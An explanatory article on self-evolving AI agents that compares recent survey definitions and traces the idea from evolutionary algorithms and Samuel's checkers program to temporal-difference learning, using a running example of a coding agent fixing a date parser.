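# Self-evolving AI agents: what they are and how the research developed from evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning to language-model agents

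## What makes an agent self-evolving

A self-evolving agent is an AI system that uses its own experience to make lasting changes to itself, aiming to perform better later. It may change the weights of its neural network, or its instructions, stored notes, tools or program code. Researchers have pursued versions of the idea since the 1950s, but most current work builds on language models, and the amount of work has grown suddenly. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 108 methods for software-writing agents alone: two from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026 up to September. The collection is curated, so it is at best a rough guide to the field's growth. Researchers use "self-evolving" and "self-improving" almost interchangeably, and they disagree about what either term covers.

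### The parts of an agent, and one failed test

An agent observes an environment, acts in it, and repeats this in pursuit of a goal. For an agent that writes software, the environment consists of the project's files, the command line, the tests and the person who set the task. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action based on what it observes, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Reward is feedback on how well the actions served the goal, often a single number. An evaluator is the source of that feedback, such as a test suite, a game score or a human. A trajectory is the ordered record of the observations, actions and results in one attempt.

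Since about 2022, the part of an agent that picks the actions has usually been a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write plans, commands and code. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so developers surround it with a scaffold, which many papers call a harness. The scaffold consists of the prompts that instruct the model, a memory of stored notes, the tools it can call, and the control code that runs the loop. The agent's policy depends on both the model and the scaffold, so editing one line of the prompt may change how the agent acts even if the weights stay the same.

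Suppose such an agent has to repair a function that reads dates from customer records. It writes a patch and runs the project's tests, and one fails, because the patch reads 03/04 as March 4 where the records mean 3 April. Several things could happen next:

- A one-off repair: the agent corrects the patch, the test passes, and the agent stops.
- A saved lesson: the agent also writes a note to its memory, for use in later tasks, that it should look at sample records before it touches a date parser.
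- Fine-tuning: a training run uses the trajectory to adjust the model's weights.
- A tool rewrite: the agent edits the program with which it runs tests, so that from now on every failure report includes the input that caused the failure.

The customer gets a working function in every case, but the agent that takes on the next job differs. In software, changes to the product are easy to confuse with changes to the agent, because code is both what the agent produces and part of the agent itself. Zhou and colleagues use separate symbols for the software artifact and the agent's reusable configuration, and the one-off repair changes only the artifact.

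### Gao and colleagues: a strategy that rewrites the agent

The fullest formal definition is that of Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, which the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2026. They model the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has goals, states, actions, probabilities for the state that follows each action, a feedback function, observations that reveal the state only in part, and a discount factor that weighs later rewards against earlier ones. They write an agent system as

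$$\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$$

Here Γ is the architecture, which sets the control flow between one or more nodes. Each node *i* has a language model ψ, a context C (its prompt and memory) and a set of tools W. The date-fixing agent has a single node. Its work on task *j* yields a trajectory τ and feedback *r*, which may come from the environment or from the agent's own judgement. A self-evolving strategy *f* turns these into the next agent system:

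$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

The designer then looks for the strategy that gives the highest total utility over a sequence of tasks, where U scores how well a system does on a task:

$$\max_f \sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j)$$

The sum runs over every task, so the mistakes an agent makes while learning lower its total. A strategy that fails ten tasks to excel at the eleventh can score below one that changes nothing. The one-off repair raises utility on the date task but leaves the agent system unchanged, so it adds nothing to any later term. The saved lesson changes C, fine-tuning changes ψ, and the tool rewrite changes W.

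The formula does not specify who carries out *f*, so it would include an agent that engineers regularly retrain after reading its logs. Gao and colleagues therefore add three criteria. First, updates must be experience-dependent, meaning that they respond to the agent's trajectories, self-generated data or feedback, and target its own weaknesses. Second, updates must be persistent, changing the policy in a way that outlasts a passing instruction. Third, the system must have some way to explore or start learning by itself, even if it also uses data that others collected. The criteria exclude standard distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, because the training data do not depend on anything the learner did.

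The saved lesson and the tool rewrite count as self-evolution. Whether the fine-tuning does depends on who initiates it. If engineers gather a month of trajectories and schedule a training run, the update draws on experience and lasts, but the survey classes the learning as "passive". If the agent itself identifies dates as a weak spot, writes itself more date exercises and triggers the run, the learning is active. Both cases could use the same algorithm and conceivably produce the same weights, but they differ in what Gao and colleagues call the "locus of autonomy".

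This third criterion is hard to apply strictly, since humans still choose the tasks, the evaluator or the budget in most systems. Gao and colleagues concede that full autonomy is an aspiration, and they describe a range rather than a rigid threshold. At the "proto-evolution" end are methods such as iterative bootstrapping, where a model trains repeatedly on its own output, and prompting that responds to feedback. At the "strong self-evolution" end, a system diagnoses its own faults and reconfigures itself with no human involved. This lenient standard lets the survey include Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer without any retraining. Self-Refine is another case of one-off repair, and it is hard to see how it meets the persistence criterion.

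### Ren and colleagues: weights, scaffold and an update operator

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, start from a simpler picture. An agent at time *t* is a pair of weights θ and scaffold Σ:

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$$

Everything else, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished plan, belongs to a temporary execution state that the agent typically discards when the task ends. Self-improvement is then an operator 𝒰 that produces the next agent:

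$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}\big(\mathcal{A}_{1:t},\ \mathcal{E}(\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t};\ \Sigma_t, \mathcal{C}_t)\big)$$

The inner term ℰ comes first. The agent runs under its current policy π in some task context 𝒞, and the run yields a learning signal in the form of trajectories, critiques, test results or proposed edits. The scaffold is an explicit input so that the agent can inspect its own prompts and tools. The operator then makes a lasting change. It takes the whole history of earlier versions as input, so an earlier version can be restored if an update does harm.

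The agent's own execution has to feed the operator, which can happen in two ways. Execution can generate experience that a separate learning procedure uses to change the weights, as in the fine-tuning case. The agent can also edit its scaffold directly as an ordinary action, as in the saved lesson and the tool rewrite. The one-off repair does not count as self-evolution because it changes only the execution state and the customer's code.

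Ren and colleagues' definition is looser than that of Gao and colleagues about who initiates the change. It allows the procedure that updates the weights to be external, so a training run scheduled by engineers qualifies as long as the data came from the agent's own behaviour. Much ordinary reinforcement learning on language-model agents therefore counts as self-improvement. Ren and colleagues seem to accept this, and they describe weight updates from trajectories as standard policy optimisation. In their view, it is changes to the scaffold that have no direct counterpart in classical reinforcement learning, because adding a tool changes the available actions and therefore the decision problem itself.

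Neither definition requires that the change actually help. Gao and colleagues ask for the objective of improving future performance, and Ren and colleagues ask for a durable update. Zhou and colleagues do require a benefit. They count a coding agent as self-evolving only if the system changes an identifiable part of itself, derives the change from coding experience, uses it in later work, and then does better than its earlier version under comparable conditions. The quantity to measure is the expected gain

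$$\Delta J_t = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,[\,s(\mathcal{A}_{t+1}, q; B) - s(\mathcal{A}_t, q; B)\,]$$

that is, the difference in score *s* between the new and the old agent, averaged over tasks *q*, with the same budget B for both. A note about dates that the agent never retrieves fails this test, and so does a note that it retrieves to no effect. Zhou and colleagues mention a real case, CTIM-Rover, which added memories from earlier tasks to an existing repair agent and did not beat the original.

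Lasting changes can also make an agent worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite skills, which are documents in which experts explain how to do something, without any tasks, runs or judgements to guide them. Every model then performed worse with the rewritten skills on every benchmark, and after thirty rounds scores on SkillsBench had fallen by 15 points on average. The rewriting moved each document toward what the model would have written from the topic alone, and the knowledge that the model would not have included was lost first. Chen calls this self-evolution, but it probably does not meet the first criterion of Gao and colleagues, because the process uses no experience. The result is a decent argument for that criterion.

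### Does the change have to last?

Other researchers count one-off repairs as self-evolution. *A Systematic Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by whether improvement comes from the model, from the environment, or from both evolving together. The model category includes "Inference-Based Evolution", in which an agent uses more computation on a single answer without changing the model's weights. For example, it might sample many solutions and take a vote, correct itself in sequence, or search through a tree of reasoning steps. Xiang and colleagues distinguish this from "Training-Based Evolution", which aims at lasting gains, but they group the two because both draw out ability that the model's weights already hold and do not fully use.

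*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similarly broad view for a different reason. It uses "self-improving" both for methods that update a deployed system's state and for methods that only use more computation, and it argues that each can help the other. For example, sampling many answers doesn't change a model, but the model can then treat the consensus as probably correct and train on it, which makes a lasting change.

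The AREX Team (2026), in *AREX-2*, goes furthest and makes refinement within a task the entire definition. The team, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, defines self-improvement as the ability to refine a solution iteratively at test time, meaning while the trained model is in use. Let *s* with index *t* be the best score the agent has reached after *t* rounds of trying, measuring and revising, and *r* with the same index the expected gain of that round. Over a budget of T rounds,

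$$\mathbb{E}[s_T] - s_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \approx \bar{r}\,T^{*}$$

where T* is the number of rounds that still bring a non-negligible gain and r̄ is the average gain in those rounds. Skill at reflection determines r̄. The ability to keep going without stalling determines T*.

To train both, the team had a teacher agent work for hours at a time on automatically scored machine learning and programming tasks. The team then selected whole trajectories by their final result, including any failed rounds, and fine-tuned an open model with 27 billion parameters to imitate the steps that made progress. With skill documents in its context, the trained agent won medals in 81.8% of the competitions in MLE-bench Lite, a machine learning benchmark. The best of the other systems compared, some of which were far larger, reached 73.7%. The trained agent also beat the team's earlier models at web research,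 although the team had added no new web research data.

The ability is real and useful, but the formula is a weak basis for calling an agent self-evolving. It tracks the best score so far, which can never fall, and an agent that simply retried at random would also tend to raise it. The team's description also requires the agent to use its own judgement of what to change, but the sum does not measure that. Under the definitions that require lasting change, *AREX-2* does not describe a self-evolving agent at any stage, because the agent's weights stay fixed in use and in training it learned from a teacher's trajectories instead of its own.

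Applied to the failed date test, the definitions give these answers:

| What follows the failed test | Gao and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues | *AREX-2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off repair | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saved lesson | Yes, if it changes later behaviour | Yes | If later work uses it and improves | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on the episode | If the system has a hand in starting it | Yes | If the system generates the update and later work improves | Yes, given little human supervision | No |
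| Tool rewrite | Yes | Yes | If later work uses it and improves | Yes | Only for its effect on the current task |

This dispute is largely about words, since nobody claims that a one-off repair leaves a better agent behind. But there is a good case for reserving "self-evolution" for lasting change. If the agent gets a second project with ambiguous dates, it will start exactly where it did before if it only made a one-off repair, while a saved lesson gives it at least a chance of a better start. Calling both self-evolution encourages readers to take a gain from extra attempts as evidence that ability is accumulating. Someone who needs a single hard problem solved overnight may still care only about gains within the task, and may reasonably want a name for them.

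Recent usage may be moving that way. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat output refinement as a separate first milestone that need not modify the underlying system. They argue that even keeping the revised answer does not lastingly improve the agent unless something reusable in the agent also changes. The survey shares three authors with that of Xiang and colleagues.

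Researchers also need to specify what counts as "lasting." In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey about robots, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state what they reset before the next independent attempt and to check what survives. Suppose the coding agent rewrites its test runner one hour into a five-hour job, uses the new version for the remaining four hours, and loses it when the operator deletes the workspace. Zhou and colleagues accept reuse within the same task, so they could count this rewrite if it brought a gain, but Han and colleagues would class it as task-local adaptation.

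### Ordinary training, continual learning and curriculum learning

Self-evolution and ordinary training both use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Gao and colleagues point out. They differ in how training decisions are made. In an ordinary pipeline, engineers curate the data, decide when to update the model, and release a version that then stays fixed. In a self-evolving pipeline, the agent's own experience guides at least some of those decisions.

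Continual learning, also known as lifelong learning, is more closely related to self-evolution. It studies how a model can learn a series of tasks without losing what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to store old examples and mix them into later training. Gao and colleagues see two differences between continual learners and self-evolving agents. A continual learner uses its stored examples to adjust weights, whereas an agent's saved lesson can enter its prompt and affect the next action directly. A continual learner also mostly takes tasks as they come, while a self-evolving agent seeks out experience. The two overlap, however, and Gao and colleagues describe some language models that train on their own answers as lifelong learning. Ren and colleagues note that an agent can still forget when the learning moves into its scaffold, and that new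 faults can arise, such as poisoned memories and tools whose meaning drifts.

Curriculum learning is narrower. It presents training examples in order of difficulty, using one component to measure how hard each example is and another to schedule them. It usually works on a fixed dataset and changes only the model's weights. If engineers chose the order, training the coding agent on simple date formats before ambiguous ones would be only curriculum learning. An agent that wrote its own exercises, ordered by difficulty, after the failed test would be using a curriculum as one part of its self-evolution.

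### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement also requires the system to get better at improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good and to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 1965, Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine that designs ever better machines. Yudkowsky, in writings from 2001 and 2007, defined the term as growth in a system's ability to improve itself, rather than in its performance on tasks.

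Han and colleagues put the difference into two equations. They call the part that does the work the learner, *x*, and the part that selects experience, builds feedback and makes updates the improver, φ:

$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

The first equation describes self-evolution, in which the current improver uses experience D to produce a new learner. In the second, an operation R revises the improver itself, and the new improver is used in the next round of self-evolution. If the improver φ never changes, the learner may keep getting better for a long time, but the process is not recursive. Wen (2026) also argues in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish recursive improvement.

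In the date example, the agent needs a routine for deciding which failures deserve a note and how to word it. The notes change only the learner, however many the agent writes. If the agent finds that its notes are too specific to help and rewrites the routine for all later notes, it has changed the improver. The tool rewrite is harder to classify because Han and colleagues draw the boundary by what a component is used for. A better test runner belongs to the learner if it is used only on customers' code, but to both the learner and the improver if the agent also uses it to check edits to its own code.

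An agent can change how it improves itself without becoming better at improving. Han and colleagues therefore grade the evidence in four levels. L0 is adaptation within a task, L1 is a lasting gain in ability, and L2 is a revised improvement process that later updates use. L3 requires proof that the revised process yields larger gains than the old one when both start from the same learners, with equal resources and independent tests. The new note-taking routine reaches L2 as soon as the agent relies on it. Yudkowsky's sense of the term requires L3, and few studies have attempted the controlled comparison needed to show it.

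*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for the mechanism. It distinguishes the policy, the learner's inductive bias (roughly, the assumptions that shape what it learns from given data), and the procedure that revises that bias. It reserves the term for systems that revise and reuse that procedure. If the note-taking routine counts as part of the bias, rewriting it would not be enough. The agent would also have to change how it rewrites such routines.

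Some papers also use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. *AREX* (2026), the predecessor of *AREX-2*, applies it to an agent that researches a single question, checks its confidence in the provisional answer, and searches again or starts over if the confidence is too low, although this repairs only that one answer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term more broadly, to AI that contributes to AI research and development in general, so that better systems speed up the work on their successors. The "self" in this case is the research process as a whole, and no individual agent in it has to change itself.

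## Evolutionary algorithms, 1950s to 1990s

The first version of machine self-improvement that anyone compared with evolution was also a research process involving people. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) estimated that sixty people might need fifty years to hand-write a program that could pass for a human in conversation. He proposed writing a simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and then educating it. Nobody would get this "child machine" right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. In Turing's comparison with evolution, the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

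He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. The evolutionary algorithms of the following decades mostly lacked that advantage. They evaluated candidates automatically and changed them at random, so nobody had to understand why a candidate failed.

### Four inventions

Three groups started separately in the 1960s, in San Diego, Berlin and Ann Arbor, and a fourth method became prominent around 1990.

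Lawrence Fogel, an engineer in San Diego, wanted to produce artificial intelligence. He thought intelligent behaviour depends on predicting one's surroundings and then choosing a suitable response. His method, evolutionary programming, evolved finite-state machines. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states and a table that gives, for each state and incoming symbol, the symbol to output and the state to enter next. Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, randomly mutated a machine, ran the parent and its offspring on the history so far, and kept whichever scored higher. The survivor made the real decisions while the search continued.

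Fogel and Fogel (1986), in *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming*, later tested the method on the repeating sequence 101110011101. Thirty earlier runs had produced no perfect predictor. When they set mutation to have a 30% chance of adding a state and a 10% chance of deleting one, five of ten runs produced a perfect predictor. They had also been trying larger machines and looser rules for keeping offspring, so the new mutation rates may not fully explain the improvement. In another test, the sequence changed partway through. Predictions got sharply worse, recovered to five correct symbols out of six, and were perfect again once the first sequence returned.

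In Berlin, the students Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel wanted to find good shapes for objects in a flow of air or water, using noisy measurements. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes the decisive trial in June 1964, which used a jointed plate in a wind tunnel. Their method made random, mostly small changes to all the variables at once and kept the new setting unless it was worse. It beat both adjusting one variable at a time and a method that followed the estimated slope. The group later evolved a nozzle, duplicating and deleting "genes" to vary its length. The resulting shape was so strange that the engineers took a while to understand why it worked.

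Evolution strategies, as the Berlin group called its methods, thus evolved lists of real numbers. Their success depends heavily on the size of the random steps. Rechenberg analysed two test functions and found that progress was fastest when roughly one mutation in five succeeded. If many more succeed, the steps are probably too small. In later versions each candidate carries its own step size σ alongside its design *y*, and an offspring changes the step size before using it. In a common form,

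$$\sigma' = \sigma\, e^{\tau z_0}, \qquad y' = y + \sigma' z$$

where τ is a constant, z₀ is a random number from a normal distribution, and *z* is a list of such numbers. A line of candidates with a badly chosen step size tends to produce poor offspring and die out, so selection tunes the steps as well as the designs. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel, in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*, gave state machines a similar ability to adjust their own mutations. In the terms of Han and colleagues, the step size belongs to the improver, so these methods do revise a small part of how they improve. The rule that changes the step size stays fixed, however. Researchers later used evolution strategies to train neural networks.

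John Holland, in Ann Arbor, was interested in adaptation in general. His genetic algorithms evolved strings of bits, mainly through crossover, which builds a new string from pieces of two parents. Holland expected selection to multiply useful fragments and crossover to combine fragments from different individuals. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, considers mutation alone "not very powerful", since it amounts to a random search around the best candidates so far. Fogel's early machines and the first Berlin experiments had nevertheless used mutation without crossover. A genetic algorithm needs only a score for each string and no information about what the bits stand for, so the same code can work on very different problems.

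John Koza, a computer scientist, applied the approach to programs in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*. He represented each program as a tree. In the tree for (x × x) + 3, the plus sign is the root, with the multiplication on one branch and the 3 on the other. Crossover swaps a randomly chosen branch of one program with a branch of another. Koza hoped to obtain working programs without specifying their size or form in advance. The user still had to list the permitted operations and supply a way to score the results. Every operation also had to accept any value another could return, so Koza made division by zero return 1, for example, to keep the offspring from crashing.

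### One generation, step by step

Despite their differences, these methods share a loop:

1. Create a population of candidate solutions, usually at random.
2. Compute each candidate's fitness, a number that measures how well it solves the problem.
3. Select parents, favouring candidates with higher fitness.
4. Combine pairs of parents by crossover, if the method uses it.
5. Mutate the offspring by making small random changes.
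6. Replace some or all of the old population with the offspring, and return to step 2.

Suppose the candidates are strings of eight bits and fitness is the number of 1s, so the best possible string is 11111111. A population of four has a total fitness of 12. If each candidate's chance of selection is proportional to its fitness, four draws might go as follows:

| Candidate | String | Fitness | Chance per draw | Times drawn |
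|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11010010 | 4 | 33% | 1 |
| B | 01101110 | 5 | 42% | 2 |
| C | 00010100 | 2 | 17% | 1 |
| D | 10000000 | 1 | 8% | 0 |

The algorithm pairs A with B and cuts both strings after the fourth bit. Swapping the ends gives 11011110, with fitness 6, and 01100010, with fitness 3. It then pairs B with C and cuts after the third bit, and the same swap gives 01110100, with fitness 4, and 00001110, with fitness 3. Finally, mutation flips only the last bit of the second child, which becomes 01100011, with fitness 4. The four children replace their parents, and average fitness rises from 3 to 4.25.

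Most of that gain came from selection, since the parents drawn already averaged 4. Crossover cannot change the total number of 1s in a pair, but it put six of them into one string, more than either parent had. Mutation put a 1 in the last position, which selection and crossover could not have done because all four original strings ended in 0. If the first two children mate in the next generation and the cut falls before the last bit, one of their offspring will be 11011111, which has seven 1s.

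This generation discarded candidate B although B was better than three of the four children. Evolution strategies come in two versions, one that lets parents compete with their offspring and one that always drops the parents. Dropping them helps the step size adapt, whereas a search that keeps them can stall when its steps become too small. But dropping parents can also make the next generation worse than the last, and Beyer and Schwefel recall that critics considered discarding good parents the height of nonsense.

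### Learning within a lifetime

Counting 1s is an easy problem because every correct bit raises the score. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated a problem with no partial credit. Each individual had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network was useful only if all 20 settings were right, which was true of one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. Evolution without learning never solved the problem. Even if an individual had the right combination by chance, mating with almost any other individual would probably have broken it up.

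They then let some connections be learned. Each gene could be 1 (the connection is present, which was correct), 0 (it is absent, which was wrong) or "?", a switch that the individual could set during its life. Learning consisted of trying random switch settings, and the individual stopped when it hit the right combination. Belew, who replicated the simulation, gives the settings: 1,000 individuals, up to 1,000 guesses each, and initial genes that were half "?", a quarter 1 and a quarter 0. An individual that succeeded after *g* guesses had fitness

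$$F(g) = 1 + \frac{19\,(1000 - g)}{1000}$$

and one that never succeeded had fitness 1.

At first hardly any individual can succeed, because a single 0 rules it out and the chance that all 20 genes avoid 0 is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But an individual that does succeed may have many times the fitness of the rest, and among such individuals fitness now rises gradually as the number of switches falls. An individual with eight switches needs 256 guesses on average, for a fitness of about 15. One with six needs 64, for a fitness of about 19. Selection therefore favours having the right genes from birth, even though nothing an individual learns enters its genes. This is the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896.

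*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that the wrong genes had disappeared by about generation 20. Roughly 55% of genes were then 1 and 45% were still "?", and these proportions did not seem to change afterwards. Evolution left so much to learning because, under the fitness formula, going from two switches to none adds less than 0.1 to fitness.

Twenty generations of 1,000 individuals is far fewer than a million individuals, but the search doesn't use fewer guesses. The first generation alone makes nearly a million, about as many as there are combinations. Hinton and Nowlan answer that a learning trial is much faster and uses far fewer resources than producing a whole organism. This is true of animals, but in a computer it depends on how much computation each step takes. They also concede that their problem, in which only one combination raises fitness, is an extreme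 case, and that the effect matters little if fitness already rises gradually toward the solution.

Houghton replaced learning with cooperation, so that a group of four succeeded if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member had the right gene. The average number of right genes rose quickly to about 16 and then more slowly, because groups at that level already succeeded 97% of the time. In both simulations, evolution needed some reward for being partly right.

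An individual's learned settings are lost when it dies, much as a coding agent that makes a one-off repair is itself unchanged. In nature, writing these settings back into the genes would require working out which genetic change produces a given learned trait, which Hinton and Nowlan explain is generally very hard to compute. Software agents can keep what they learn more easily because they can store it directly.

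### Test cases that evolve too

In those simulations, the problem never changed. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, let the tests evolve alongside the solutions. He was looking for small sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that sort any list of a given length. Each step compares the items in two set positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For 16 items, researchers had reduced the number of comparisons from 65 in 1962 to 60 in a network that M. W. Green found in 1969.

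Hillis ran a population of 65,536 sorting networks on a parallel computer with as many processors. A network's fitness was the share of sample lists that it sorted correctly. The better half of the population bred with mates from nearby positions on a grid. Hillis started every network with the 32 comparisons that begin most of the best known networks, so evolution had to find only the rest. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network that sorted correctly had 65 comparisons.

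He saw two problems. The population got stuck on a few decent designs that had to get worse before they could improve. Also, after a few generations almost every network passed most of the tests, so the scores hardly distinguished good networks from mediocre ones. To address both problems, he added a second population of "parasites", each a set of 10 to 20 test lists. A parasite's fitness was the number of its lists that the network at the same grid position failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design became common, test lists that exposed its flaw spread too, and the design lost its advantage. The tests also stayed informative, so each network needed only a few per generation.

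With parasites, the best network had 61 comparisons. This was fewer than the 65 from ordinary evolution and fewer than all three human records before Green's, but one more than Green's 60. Hillis writes that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he does not report how many runs he made, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The experiment is an early case of co-evolution between a solver and its tasks, in which the tasks get harder because the solver has improved.

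Co-evolution can also fail through disengagement, in which the tests become so hard that every network fails them all and the scores again don't show which networks are better. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) reports that it can help to make the tests, or "parasites", milder, so that they gain nothing from defeating their hosts as completely as possible. It tests this remedy on sorting networks.

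Green's record still stands. *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*, by Dobbelaere, lists 60 comparisons as the best known size for 16 items and 57 as the proven lower bound, so a smaller network may exist. Dobbelaere's search program SorterHunter also reached 60, and it improved the records for several larger numbers of items. Mathematicians have proved the smallest size only for up to 12 items, according to *Optimal sorting networks*, a list of open problems that its maintainer checked in August 2026. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent that tried to beat the record of 180 comparisons for 31 items, partly by mutating networks much as Hillis did. The agent started from the record network but only matched the record.

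### What these methods lacked

Ren and colleagues do not call the learning programs of the 1950s self-improving, because the programs' learning algorithms never changed. This standard is stricter than the definition they apply to modern agents, but evolutionary algorithms have the same limitation. Fogel's state machines probably come closest to self-evolving agents, since they changed with experience while acting on their surroundings. However, a human-written procedure outside the machines made those changes.

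People also wrote the fitness function, and the results depended on what it rewarded. Fogel and Fogel gave their machines the sequence 101001000…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last. The machines came to predict mostly zeros, which scores well without modeling the pattern because the ones become rarer. When a sequence contained noise, the machines grew to the maximum size and fitted the noise too. In some experiments, the researchers added a penalty for each state. Hillis automated the choice of tests, but he still defined success and supplied half of the record-length network himself.

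The ways of varying candidates were also fixed, apart from details such as the step size. In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolving the learning procedures too. A deeper difficulty was that random edits to a working program nearly always break it. Hillis made this point about sorting networks, where almost any mutation of a correct network yields an incorrect one. He worked around the problem by searching short networks that did not have to be correct and giving them credit for each list they sorted. Partial credit is harder to give for ordinary software. A random change to a date parser will most likely stop it from running, and Koza's precautions ensured only that a program would run, not that it would do anything useful.

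Ren and colleagues write that earlier self-improving systems had to search enormous spaces of low-level code or network weights. Language models have since narrowed that search. A language model can read a failed test and propose an edit that addresses the cause, which is roughly the advantage Turing expected a human experimenter to have over evolution.

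## Reinforcement learning and self-play, 1959 to 1998

Most evolutionary algorithms give each candidate one score for its whole performance and change only its offspring. Reinforcement learning instead improves a single agent during its lifetime. The agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts itself to choose rewarded actions more often, without needing a teacher who knows the right action.

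The reward often comes late. A checkers player who loses after 34 moves has to work out which of them were mistakes, and some may have been excellent. This is the credit-assignment problem, and researchers were trying to solve it in much of the early work on reinforcement learning.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel finished his first learning program for checkers in 1955 and showed it on television the next year. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes two ways the program learned. In both, it looked a few moves ahead and assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. It could rarely search to the end of the game, so it scored the last positions it reached with an evaluation function, a weighted sum of features such as piece advantage and mobility.

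The first method was rote learning. The program stored positions from its games along with the scores its look-ahead had produced. If a three-move search, counting each side's moves separately, reached a stored position whose score also came from a three-move search, the result was in effect a six-move search. Storing the new score extended the look-ahead further in later games. The program deleted positions it had not used for a while. It also shrank each score slightly for every move of distance, because otherwise it would score quick and slow wins the same and could move aimlessly in a won position.

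The memory eventually held about 53,000 positions. The program opened well and recognised most winning and losing endings early, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that a much better middle game would require storing at least twenty times as many positions.

The second method adjusted the evaluation function, so that experience with one position could help with others. The program acted as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha could change its function after each move, while Beta's stayed fixed throughout a game. Alpha compared its score for the previous position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, the old one had presumably been too low, so Alpha shifted weight toward the features that had favoured the old position. If it was lower, Alpha did the opposite. The function used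 16 adjustable features from a list of 38, and Alpha regularly replaced the least useful one. When Alpha won, Beta copied its function. When Alpha had lost three games, the program drastically changed Alpha's weights in case it was stuck. Training a program against copies or earlier versions of itself is now called self-play.

Alpha began a first series of 28 games with equal weights and played extremely poorly. By the end it approached the level of a better-than-average player, but its progress was erratic, and at least 20 different features had held the largest weight at some point. One cause was that Alpha credited positions that allowed a spectacular move rather than the earlier positions that had made the move possible. Samuel corrected this and made other changes to the procedure. In a second series, Alpha won 18 games, drew six and lost four, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in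 the first. Beta copied Alpha less often this time, partly because of a programming error, so it may have been an easier opponent.

Samuel did not let the program adjust one feature, piece advantage, because with its sign reversed the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers. Fixing this feature also kept Alpha from learning a useless scoring function. Alpha's corrections only brought successive scores into agreement, and a function that counted the squares on the board would have done this perfectly, since the count never changes, without helping to choose moves. A later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported much stronger play from new techniques, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

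### Value functions and temporal-difference learning

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, identified Samuel's correction as the earliest use of temporal-difference learning and gave the first proof that such a method converges to correct predictions. The method learns a value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows its policy. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value of a position is the probability of winning from it. An agent with accurate values can judge a move by the position it leads to, without waiting for the end of the game.

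Temporal-difference learning adjusts each estimate toward the next one. In its simplest form,

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

where *s* with index *t* is the state at step *t* and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction. At the last step, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate.

Sutton gives an example that shows why this can beat learning from the result alone. A player reaches a position it has never seen, then a position that it knows from long experience to win only 10% of the time, and then wins anyway. Say the estimate for the new position starts at 0.5 and α is 0.2. The temporal-difference update is

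$$0.5 + 0.2\,(0.1 - 0.5) = 0.42$$

If the player learned from the final result instead, the update would raise the estimate to 0.5 + 0.2 (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Lowering the estimate is more sensible because the new position led to a bad one and the player then got lucky. This assumes the 10% is right for this game. If the player always wins from the bad position when it follows the new one, learning from the result does better.

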